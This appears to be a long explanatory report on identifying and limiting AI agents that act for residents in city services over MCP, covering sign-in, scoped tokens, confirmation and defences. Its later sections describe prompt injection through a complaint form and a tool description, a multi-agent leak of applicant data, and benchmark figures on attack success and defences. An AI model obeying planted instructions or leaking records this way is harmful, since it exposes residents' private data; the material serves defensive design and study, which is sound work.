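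The first is issuer validation, which prevents mix-up attacks, in which an attacker makes an assistant mistake one sign-in service for another. Suppose Ana connects her assistant to a recipe server whose owner also runs a malicious sign-in service. When she tries to sign in, that service redirects her browser to the city's real sign-in page. She recognizes the page and her assistant's name, so she approves. The city sends a code to the assistant, which treats it as coming from the malicious service and sends it there, along with the secret. The attacker can exchange the two for a token to Ana's city account.

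Now the city's reply can include an identifier for the city's sign-in service. The assistant compares it with the service it recorded before opening the browser, finds that they differ, and stops. Model Context Protocol describes this attack as more common where one program connects to many servers, as AI assistants do. The check depends on the city's sign-in service sending the identifier, which the specification recommends but doesn't yet require. If a service neither sends one nor advertises that it will, the assistant goes ahead without the check.

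Assistants must now also record which sign-in service issued each credential that identifies them, and register again when the issuer changes. Otherwise, if Ana's city switched to a new sign-in vendor, an assistant might present the credentials it got from the old one. The sign-in could fail, or the new vendor could receive a credential that still works somewhere else. If a developer set up the credentials by hand, the assistant should show an error instead of trying them with the new vendor.

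The revision phases out dynamic client registration, which let any program send its details to a sign-in service and receive an ID. The Model Context Protocol blog describes two problems with this method. The same assistant on two computers got two IDs, so an administrator might see thousands of records for one application. Anyone could also flood the service with registrations, since each one added a record to its database. South's main concern is that these records had no link to a real developer, which left nobody to contact when an assistant misbehaved.

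The replacement is a client metadata document, a short file that the developer publishes on its website. The file's web address serves as the assistant's ID, and the sign-in service fetches the file to learn the assistant's name and where it may send codes. Each application needs only one ID, and the city can block or allow a developer by its web domain. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already supported these documents before July. It still permits the old method for compatibility, but its maintainers plan to remove it.

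A metadata document shows who controls a web address, but not whether they are honest. Someone could publish a document that uses the name of Ana's assistant, so the sign-in page has to show both the name and the domain that will receive the code. Assistants installed on a computer are harder to protect because they receive the code at a local address. If Ana installs a malicious program, it can give the genuine assistant's web address as its own ID and wait for the code at a local address. The specification recommends an extra warning in such cases. The blog proposes a stronger remedy, in which the developer's servers sign a short-lived statement vouching for each genuine copy.

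### Identifying a running agent

Even a genuine metadata document identifies only the application, as Dissanayaka points out. The security vendor Tigera likewise argues in *MCP's Auth Hardening* that agent identity and delegation remain outside the specification. A city needs some other way to tell which of Ana's two conversations sent the call.

For agents that the city runs, such as its permit agent, South expects organisations to add details of the model, its provider and its version to the accounts they already give to software. A system called SPIFFE can automatically issue each running program a short-lived identity, but it relies on control over the machines where the programs run. The city may have that control for its own agent, but it doesn't have it for Ana's assistant.

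For agents like Ana's, South proposes an identity derived from the user's session, separate from Ana's own but dependent on her authority. A more ambitious proposal gives each running agent a globally unique ID and its own cryptographic keys, so that it can prove its identity to anyone without a central service. Either approach could help staff trace a mistaken renewal to one conversation, but it would not show that the agent was working correctly. Tracing works only if the developer assigns IDs properly and keeps the matching records.

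Older city systems may not be able to use any of this information. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them. This follows guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, to separate the point where a system intercepts a call from the service that decides whether to allow it. The gateway could read a token that identifies both Ana and her assistant, then send the permit database the simple key it accepts. That key would identify only the gateway, so the gateway would have to record which person and assistant each call came from.

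The IETF is working on how these pieces fit together. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of writing new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an actor. Much of this work is unfinished, as is OAuth 2.1, which MCP builds on.

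| Work | What it would give a city | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Tokens that identify a person and an actor | IETF Proposed Standard |
| MCP's sign-in rules | The sequence Ana's assistant follows | Published specification, optional for servers |
| OAuth 2.1 | The basis of that sequence | IETF draft |
| Client metadata documents | One ID per application | IETF working-group draft |
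| Proposal by Kasselman and colleagues | Guidance on identifying agents | Replaced by a working-group draft |
| Actor profile by McGuinness | One format for actors across kinds of token | Individual draft |
| Agent identities described by South | IDs for running agents | Proposals in a white paper |

A city writing a contract today could reasonably require token exchange. Requiring one particular format for a running agent's identity would be risky, since vendors are already developing their own formats and these don't work well together.

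### Three cases that don't fit the sequence

Ana also looks after her father, who has a disabled parking permit and can no longer manage his own affairs. The sign-in sequence assumes that the person whose record it is will sign in and approve the request, which he can't do. Ana could use his password, but then the city would have the same problem as with a shared password for an agent, and would also wrongly conclude that her father had approved the request himself.

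Token exchange can represent the situation better. Her father would be the subject, the assistant the current actor, and Ana the actor before it. The standard also has a field stating that one person may act for another. The sign-in service could check this field before issuing the token, and the check has to happen there because the permit database is not allowed to base its decision on an earlier actor. The field only records authority that Ana already has, so for this case the city needs a register of representatives more than a new protocol. Before adding an entry, someone at the city must look at a power of attorney or similar document and decide which services it covers. They must also remove the entry when the authority ends.

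A resident without a digital identity can't complete step 4. The city could ask for less proof of identity where an errand allows it. A registry appointment might need only a phone number. For a permit renewal, the city could print a single-use code on the reminder letter. The code would show that the caller has the letter, but not that the caller is the permit holder. That might be enough to renew an existing permit at the same address, but not to change the address or see the full record. Some residents will have neither an account nor an assistant, so the city has to keep the phone line and the counter open whatever it builds for agents.

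The third case is a report that the city wants to let people make anonymously. Anonymity matters more to a tenant reporting a landlord than to someone reporting a streetlight. Because sign-in is optional in MCP, the city can offer a reporting tool that requires no token. But once an assistant has a token for a server, the protocol requires it to attach that token to every request it sends there. If the city puts `report_streetlight` and `renew_permit` on the same server, Ana's report may become identifiable once she signs in to renew her permit. The city can avoid this by running anonymous reporting on a separate server with its own address and no sign-in.

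The city has less protection against spam when reports don't include a name. It could still leave out the resident's name but require the assistant's developer to identify itself, and then limit how many reports it accepts from each developer. That would stop a flood of reports from one source, but only the developer could link Ana to her report, and the rule would exclude a resident who wrote her own program and didn't register it. For streetlight reports, filtering duplicates and limiting the rate of calls may be enough.

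### Whether the city should identify every caller

Identifying every caller would make faults easier to trace, but it would also let the city build a detailed picture of each resident. South describes a tension between accountability and privacy, because the records that make an agent traceable can also be used to follow a person from one service to another. For example, a sign-in service shared by the permit office, the registry and the library would record each time Ana's assistant asked for access to any of them, whereas a resident who asks about parking rules in person leaves no such record.

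Some services can't work without identifying the caller. The city has to know where Ana lives before it can sell her a resident's permit, and it needs to know which assistant acted if the charge is wrong. It may also need to recognise when one person is running many agents that compete for the same appointments. These are good reasons to identify the callers of particular tools, but they don't justify requiring a name from someone who asks for tomorrow's parking rules.

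Where identification is necessary, the city can limit what each department learns. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the minimum necessary data in a token, which sometimes means keeping the user anonymous or pseudonymous. The sign-in service could give Ana one identifier at the permit office and another at the library, so the two departments couldn't match their records by identifier alone. The sign-in service could still link the two identifiers, so the city would need rules on how long the service keeps its records and who may see them.

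Cryptographic methods such as anonymous credentials and zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a person prove a single fact without revealing who they are. Ana could prove that she lives in the city and get the residents' price at a swimming pool without giving her name. South considers these methods promising but says that combining them with existing identity standards and regulation remains difficult. They would do little to protect Ana's identity when she applies for a parking permit, because the city needs her number plate.

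None of these measures limits what the assistant's developer can learn. The permit office, the registry and public works might each see only one errand, while the developer's systems handle all three, along with whatever else Ana told her assistant. The city can't prevent this through its sign-in service, but it can avoid adding to the problem by returning only the data each errand needs.

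## What an agent may do: scopes, limits and human confirmation

Once the city knows that a call comes from Ana's assistant, acting for Ana, it must decide what the assistant may do to her permit. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, to limit the damage from a mistake or an attack. An agent's job is harder to define in advance. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. Ana's assistant may renew a permit today and look up a council vote tomorrow, depending on what she asks.

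### Access lists, scopes and capabilities

An access list is attached to a record and shows who may read or change that record. Staff can easily review the list and withdraw access by deleting a line. But the list doesn't limit access to a particular task, so an AI assistant allowed to change a resident's permit could do so at any time and for any reason.

A scope is a named permission attached to an access token, such as `permits:read`. Ana grants it when she signs in, and the city's server refuses any call that needs a scope the token lacks. Most developers know how to use scopes, but one scope usually covers a whole class of records or operations.

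A capability is an unforgeable object that grants one specific permission, such as renewing one permit. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, trace the idea to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it holds for another purpose. An assistant with standing access to Ana's account could be tricked this way. A thief may be able to use a stolen capability, so Suresh and Gao also tie each one to a particular agent and session.

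These methods overlap, and a city could reasonably use all of them, with access lists for its own staff, scopes for ordinary lookups and something close to a capability for write actions.

Under MCP's sign-in rules, an assistant should request the scopes that the server lists when it first refuses a call. If the refusal lists none, the assistant requests every scope the server advertises, according to the Model Context Protocol specification. A city that leaves the scope out of its refusals will therefore get broader requests than it needs. The assistant can request more scopes later, but it should keep those it requested before, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. This keeps Ana from losing access halfway through an errand, but it also causes her assistant's permissions to accumulate.

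### What "permits:write" would allow

Suppose the city defines a single scope for changing permits, `permits:write`, and Ana approves it so that her assistant can renew hers. The assistant could then also:

- buy a permit for a second car
- replace the number plate on her permit with someone else's
- change her address, which could move her to another parking zone
- cancel the permit, even in a zone with a waiting list
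- pay whatever fee the system charges, as often as it calls
- change her father's disabled permit, if the city has registered her as his representative
- do any of this next week, if the token is still valid

An assistant that misunderstood "sort out my parking" could do several of these things even without an attacker. If the city split the scope into `permits:renew`, `permits:edit` and `permits:cancel`, an assistant given only `permits:renew` could not change the plate or address or cancel the permit. The scope would still not limit which permit the assistant renews, how much it pays or how many times it renews. Creating a separate scope for every permit and price would soon leave the city with thousands of them.

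### The same permission with limits

RFC 9396, an IETF standard from 2023, lets a program request permission as structured data. Each request has a type, which determines what other fields it contains. For Ana's renewal, the main contents of the resulting token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.city.example",
  "aud": "https://permits.city.example/mcp",
  "sub": "ana-7f3",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
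  "jti": "grant-90215",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791368100,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "parking_permit_renewal",
      "actions": ["renew"],
      "identifier": "P-20718",
      "vehicle": "KLM 482",
      "max_fee": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "60.00" },
      "max_uses": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The token expires (`exp`) 900 seconds, or fifteen minutes, after the sign-in service issues it (`iat`). The standard defines the `type`, `actions` and `identifier` fields, while the city defines the vehicle, the fee ceiling and the number of uses. Ana doesn't need to see these fields. The sign-in page can show her a request to let the assistant renew the permit for KLM 482 once, within the next fifteen minutes, for at most $60.

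Developers elsewhere won't know which fields this city uses for a parking permit renewal. The city could publish the format and hope that they support it in their assistants. It could also let assistants request a simple `permits:renew` scope, then have the resident choose the permit and the spending limit on the city's own page. The second option seems more practical because it requires less work from developers.

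Writing a limit into a token does not enforce it. Several parts of the city's system have to do that.

| Limit | Where the city enforces it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen minutes | Gateway | It only has to compare the token with the clock |
| Renewals only | Gateway | The tool's name is in a header |
| One vehicle | Policy engine | It has to compare the inputs with the token and the permit record |
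| At most $60 | Department system | It knows the final fee when it charges the card |
| One use | Department system | It can record the use and the renewal together |

The policy engine uses the city's rules to decide whether to allow a call, and an enforcement point such as the gateway carries out the decision. Keeping the two separate lets the city change a rule, for example to stop renewals for people with unpaid fines, without rewriting every server.

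Single use is the hardest limit to enforce. If two copies of the server receive the same token at the same moment, both may find it unused and renew the permit. To prevent this, the permit database should record the token's ID (`jti`) and the new expiry date in one transaction and refuse any ID it already has. If the connection drops after a renewal and the assistant repeats the call with the same token, the database can use that record to return the original receipt without charging Ana again.

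AgentCap divides the work similarly. Its policy engine runs seven checks on each proposed call before issuing a signed capability, and a gateway verifies the capability just before the call goes through. In the sample rules for a bank, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Suresh and Gao measured a median time of less than 0.2 milliseconds for each step, so delay is a weak reason not to check every call.

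### A half-finished renewal

Sometimes the city needs another answer before it can finish, such as whether Ana wants a six-month or a one-year permit. The server can give the model an application number to pass back in the next call, as with a held registry slot. Model Context Protocol recommends this method now that it has no sessions. The server can also pause the call and return its question with a piece of text called `requestState`, which the assistant must send back unchanged with the answer.

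Neither the application number nor `requestState` proves who is calling. The model can see the number, and Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, warns that an assistant's ordinary logs may keep a copy of `requestState`. Suppose Ana's draft is application 5521 and the permit server accepts that number from anyone with a valid token. A neighbour who guessed the number could sign in as himself, read her address and put his own number plate on her application. The server therefore has to check on every call that the token belongs to the application's owner. It should also check that Ana hasn't withdrawn the assistant's access since the previous step.

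The returned text needs further protection because a malicious assistant could alter it. In Körbächer's example, the text records that a user is at step one of deleting three files. The caller changes this to step two and substitutes a different file, so the server skips the confirmation and deletes the wrong file. In Ana's case, someone might change "awaiting payment" to "paid".

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires a cryptographic check for tampering whenever the text affects what the caller may do. It also recommends including the caller's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. The fingerprint would stop an assistant from applying Ana's consent for one permit to another. Someone could still send the same valid text twice, so the permit database must also ensure that it is used only once.

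### How well these limits work in tests

Most tests of such controls measure how often the agent follows instructions planted in material it reads. They also measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because a control that blocked every call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from completing those tasks.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules. The model reads the user's task and lists the permitted tools and inputs, and Progent blocks every other call. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules. A change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, checks this. Any expansion needs approval, either from a person or through an automatic setting. For Ana, the rule for `renew_permit` could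 be narrowed to her permit number automatically once the agent learned it, but adding `change_address` would need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. These figures come from a setting that approved every expansion, as a careless user might, so they mostly reflect the rules the model wrote rather than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the rules and removed inappropriate ones, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo.

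Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules by hand from the descriptions of the tools and tasks, and did not change them during the tests.

| Control and model | Benchmark | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little |
| Progent, GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points lower |
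| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points lower |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points lower |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points lower |

Researchers dispute how much Progent hinders legitimate tasks. When Suresh and Gao ran it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap. They found that Progent's generated rules often blocked legitimate inputs that the model hadn't anticipated. But AgentCap is their own system, and they ran each condition only once. Other recent work suggests that such controls can have little effect on task completion. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a control that checks each call just before it runs, using eight benchmarks and three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and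 tied for lowest in another 14, while task completion fell by at most three points.

How a control refuses a call also affects how many tasks agents complete. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested agents on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service and so is closer to a permit office than most of these benchmarks. Without a guard, agents completed 72.7% of tasks but made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. They completed 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals and 68.9% when it only refused. Only the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% was statistically significant. If Ana's renewal costs $72, the server should therefore explain that the fee is above her $60 limit, so that the assistant can ask her what to do.

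These tests can exaggerate what the rules achieve because, as *Sapien* (2026) points out, they usually mix the effect of the rules with the model's own resistance to planted instructions. AgentCap's results suggest this problem, since attacks still succeeded with GPT-4o but not with GPT-5.4. *Sapien* instead assumes that attackers can steer the agent and checks whether the rules would permit the attack. This is more useful to a city, because the city doesn't choose the model inside Ana's assistant.

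### Operations and purposes

Even a token as narrow as Ana's describes an operation and not a purpose, so it still doesn't show that she wants this renewal.

AgentCap tries to deal with this by making the model declare a purpose from a fixed list with every call. The declaration only prevents the agent from using a capability issued for one purpose while declaring another. Suresh and Gao don't treat it as proof, since a misled model can declare a false purpose. Their check on where inputs come from is more useful. For a bank transfer, the recipient has to appear in the user's request or another trusted source, so an account number found only in an e-mail doesn't count. Ana's assistant could apply the same check to the number plate on her permit.

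The city can't check the purpose of a call itself, because it receives the call but not Ana's conversation with the assistant. It can make the purpose matter less by limiting what the call can do. A token that allows one renewal of an existing permit, for the same car and at most $60, has few harmful uses. This works less well for reading data, because no scope limits what the assistant's developer later does with Ana's address. The city has to rely on contracts and the law to limit that.

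### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose Ana lets her assistant read her permit record and file service requests. Both permissions are reasonable, but if the assistant copies her address and number plate into a streetlight report, and the city publishes the text of its reports, anyone can read those details.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a user asking an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so checking only the last step would miss the problem.

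One remedy is to prevent an agent from holding certain permissions together. AgentCap includes a program that checks for dangerous pairs before anyone uses the rules. In a customer-service example with eight capabilities, it classified all 28 pairs and listed six as prohibited. It also found two conflicting rules that made it impossible to delete a customer. A city with 40 tools would have 780 pairs, and some harmful sequences need three steps. Sorting tools into groups, such as those that read personal data and those that publish text, would make the work manageable.

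Hossain and colleagues instead track where the contents of each file came from. In tests, their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions for one agent, harmful results fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of cases. But a monitor can only follow data that passes through it. If Ana's assistant reads her record from the city and then emails it to someone, the city can observe only the first step, and only the assistant's own software can observe both.

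Repeated payments are easier for a city to control. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attacker who split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. Ana's $60 ceiling protects her only if the city also limits her assistant's total spending across several tokens.

### More permissions than people can understand

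Requiring a separate permission for each task reduces the damage from each mistake, but someone has to approve every request. South expects people to face thousands of requests as agents spread, and to start approving them by reflex. Approving broad permissions in advance would avoid the interruptions, but it conflicts with the principle of least privilege, particularly for an agent whose tasks nobody can predict.

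Ana only needs to understand one sentence about her permit, and the city's software can turn that sentence into the fields of a token. Automatic checks can also handle changes that only remove permissions. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed rule changes expanded permissions and needed approval.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes another approach, in which people write reusable rules about consequences such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. Ana might tell her assistant to ask before spending more than $20, whichever service it is using. She could understand that rule more easily than a list of scopes from every city department. The rule would supplement the city's limits but could not replace them, because the city can't verify that her assistant applies it.

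### How MCP asks for confirmation

The city can use the same kind of pause to ask for Ana's consent. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers: accept, decline and cancel. Cancelling means that Ana closed the question without choosing, so the city shouldn't treat it as consent.

The server can request input from Ana in two ways. In form mode, the assistant displays the questions and returns her answers, which suits a choice between a six-month and a one-year permit. In URL mode, the assistant opens a web page where she deals with the city directly. MCP forbids servers from using forms to request passwords or payment details, so Ana would have to enter a card number on a web page.

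URL mode also gives the city better evidence of consent. With a form, the server receives "accept" from the assistant's software, and the city can't tell whether Ana pressed the button or the software answered for her. On its own page, the city can ask her to sign in and confirm. In URL mode, "accept" only means that Ana agreed to open the page, so the server has to check its own records to see whether she confirmed. It also has to check that the person on the page is the one whose assistant made the call. Otherwise, someone could start a renewal and send Ana the link to pay for it.

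Some assistants don't support these questions, and a server must not send them to an assistant that hasn't declared support. Körbächer recommends that the server refuse a destructive operation in that case. For Ana's permit, the refusal could include the address of the ordinary renewal page.

### Which city actions should wait for a person

When deciding whether an agent should pause for a person's confirmation, the city has to consider what the action costs, whether anyone can reverse it, whom else it affects, and what the person has already approved.

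| Action | What could go wrong | Should the city ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a streetlight | A crew makes an unnecessary trip | No; staff can close duplicates |
| Renew a permit within the approved limits | Ana needs a refund | Not again, if she approved the limits minutes ago |
| Renew at a higher fee | Ana pays more than she agreed to | Yes, on the city's page |
| Book a free registry appointment | Someone else loses the slot | Usually no; make cancelling easy |
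| Cancel a permit in a zone with a waiting list | The city gives the place to someone else | Yes |
| Report a neighbour for a building violation | An inspector visits the neighbour | Yes |
| Lower a bollard | Someone gets hurt | Yes, but a city operator should decide |

Ana's approval of the last two actions isn't enough to protect other people. She can confirm that she wants to report a neighbour, but the city still has to judge whether the complaint justifies an inspection. She also can't consent on a cyclist's behalf to a bollard moving.

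A confirmation question should also say whether the person can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that tools show this and require stronger confirmation when recovery would be difficult. Before Ana confirms a cancellation, the city could tell her that she would go to the back of the waiting list.

### How carefully people approve requests

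Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests. The largest measurements come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe.

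In a controlled test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures while making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Ana would when paying with her own card. The refusal rate for a city payment could well be higher. Even so, 13.6% is too low for a city to rely on confirmation alone to prevent harmful actions.

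The content of a request matters too. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four designs and asked each volunteer to judge 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
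| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence brought a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. They probably paid more attention than Ana would, because their only task was to review requests and half of those were harmful.

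Poor confirmation requests can also lead people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. Ana's assistant may also show her requests from her bank, her employer and dozens of shops, so the city can't control how tired of them she is when its own request appears.

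Asking for confirmation less often helps only if the city keeps the right requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated several approval policies, assuming that each request made the next approval more likely. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions it no longer asked about. The exact figures depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which the simulation didn't measure.

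Asking about a whole plan may work better than asking about each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a plan. Anthropic found that its users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes and 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but they are at least reading it. Ana's assistant could show her all three errands at once, with the $60 limit and the appointment time, and ask again only if something changed. The city should still enforce the limit in its own systems, in case she approves the plan without reading it.

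## When a permitted agent is misled

The limits in the last section work best when an agent asks for what its principal wants. An agent with valid credentials and sensible permissions can still do harm if someone else influences what it asks for. This problem is older than AI agents. Norm Hardy named it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, a short account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

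Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the computer, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory that held the company's billing records, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. A customer who knew the name of the billing file gave it as the place for the debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records, which the customer had no right to change.

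A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, the unforgeable permissions described in the last section. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not provide a capability for it.

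### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

A prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AgentDojo* (2024). Ana's request, the descriptions of her tools and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text. Developers train models to follow Ana's instructions rather than any on the web page, but this training sometimes fails.

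In a direct prompt injection, the user types the injected text. In an indirect one, someone plants it where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a public record. Indirect injection creates a confused deputy problem, because the agent acts with the authority of a person who may never have seen the text.

Capabilities solve less of this problem for a language model than they did for the compiler. The compiler's code fixed the purpose of each file it wrote and lacked only a way to express that purpose, which capabilities supplied. A language model has no reliable record of whose instruction led to a particular call. If Ana's assistant legitimately holds one capability to read her permit and another to send e-mail, planted text could still lead it to e-mail the permit's contents to the wrong person.

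### A complaint that the city's agent reads

Suppose a city runs an agent that sorts housing complaints. For each complaint, the agent looks up open cases at the same address, chooses a category, and e-mails the complainant to say whether the city already knows about the problem. Anyone can submit the complaint form, which has a free-text box. Someone writes instructions for the agent in the box, and the agent sends them a reply containing other tenants' names and complaints.

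| Step | What the city relied on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone submits a complaint | Most people who use the form have a real problem | This writer wanted other people's records |
| The agent reads the text | The model will treat it as a description of a problem | The model treated part of it as an instruction |
| The agent opens other tenants' cases | The request comes from the agent's own account | The account was genuine, but the writer influenced what the agent did with the records |
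| The agent sends its reply | The agent may write to any complainant | The reply contained details the complainant had no right to see |

Nobody stole a password or a token, and every system allowed only what its rules permitted.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, produced a similar leak in a test with three cooperating agents. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The agents sent the summary to the colleague and also to an outside e-mail address. All three agents were using one of the strongest known defences, but it failed where one agent passed text to another.

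### A tool description that Ana's assistant reads

Someone can also mislead Ana's assistant through the description that comes with every MCP tool, before the assistant reads any e-mail or web page. Suppose Ana connects a parking-reminder tool from a company she found online. The company has worded the description so that her assistant supplies her home address and permit number, although a reminder needs neither. The assistant looks up her permit on the city's server and passes both details to the reminder tool.

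The city allowed the lookup because Ana had approved it. Ana relied on the tool's advertised purpose and probably never read its description. Her assistant's developer relied on tool makers to write honest descriptions. The city can't see the call to the reminder tool, so it can only limit how much of the permit record it returns.

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counts tool descriptions and servers' replies among the untrusted material that can influence an agent. It also mentions a 2025 case in which an update to an MCP server made it secretly send an attacker a copy of every e-mail it processed. The server itself was malicious, so nobody had to mislead a model, but the case shows that a tool can become dangerous after a user has approved it. An assistant could keep a copy of each approved description and ask Ana to approve the tool again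 if the text changes. That would not detect a server that changed its behaviour but kept its description.

### The combination that makes harm possible

Both agents read untrusted text, had access to private data, and could send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak.

| Condition | The city's agent | Ana's assistant | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The complaint | The tool's description | Use only tools that the developer has reviewed; this can't work for a public form |
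| Private data | Other tenants' cases | Ana's permit record | Let the agent open only the case it is handling |
| A way to send data out | The e-mail reply | The call to the reminder tool | Send every complainant the same acknowledgement |

A misled agent that can change records can do damage without access to private data. If it can close cases, for example, it might close a neighbour's complaint. The least-privilege controls in the last section help by limiting what a misled agent can reach.

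A server that offers only public data, such as Boston's, could still deliver untrusted text, even though it can't leak private records or change anything. If a city's open data included descriptions written by residents, an instruction planted in one description would reach every assistant that retrieved it, including some with access to their users' e-mail.

### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Much of the evidence about defences comes from AgentDojo or benchmarks based on it. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, for its four simulated settings, and a smaller number of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which produced 629 security tests. Each test plants text in a place that an outsider could realistically control, then runs the agent on the user's task.

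Ordinary code checks the result, for example whether any money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might mislead it too. They measure how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. Their 2024 attack rates are out of date, but researchers still use the design.

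### Filtering the text

A filter examines incoming text and blocks or removes anything that looks like an instruction to the agent. Developers can also mark outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside the marks. Or they can repeat the user's request after each tool's reply. These methods are easy to add to an existing agent, but they depend on a model's learned behaviour, so they can't guarantee that the agent won't be misled.

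*AutoDojo* (2026) tested one filter, PIGuard, on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded in 8.2% of tests overall and 13.2% of the banking tests.

A complaint form would probably be harder to filter than a bank statement, because people who write to a city often give it instructions, such as to send an inspector today or close an old case. A filter would have to distinguish these from instructions meant for the agent, and it would sometimes be wrong. The city should therefore send suspicious complaints to a member of staff rather than reject them automatically.

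### Separating the planner from the reader

Another approach is to make the important decisions before the agent reads any untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent first chose the tools it needed and then lost access to the others. This reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to change something. This defense doesn't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the tests. The complaint agent has this problem because its job is to read cases and send replies.

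The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The planner reads the trusted request and decides which calls to make, but never sees untrusted text. The reader sees the untrusted text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. For a housing complaint, the planner might write this program in advance:

```python
complaint = get_complaint("C-3381")
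related = find_open_cases(complaint.address)

category = ask_reader(
    "Choose one: noise, heating, rubbish, other",
    complaint.text
)
reply = ask_reader(
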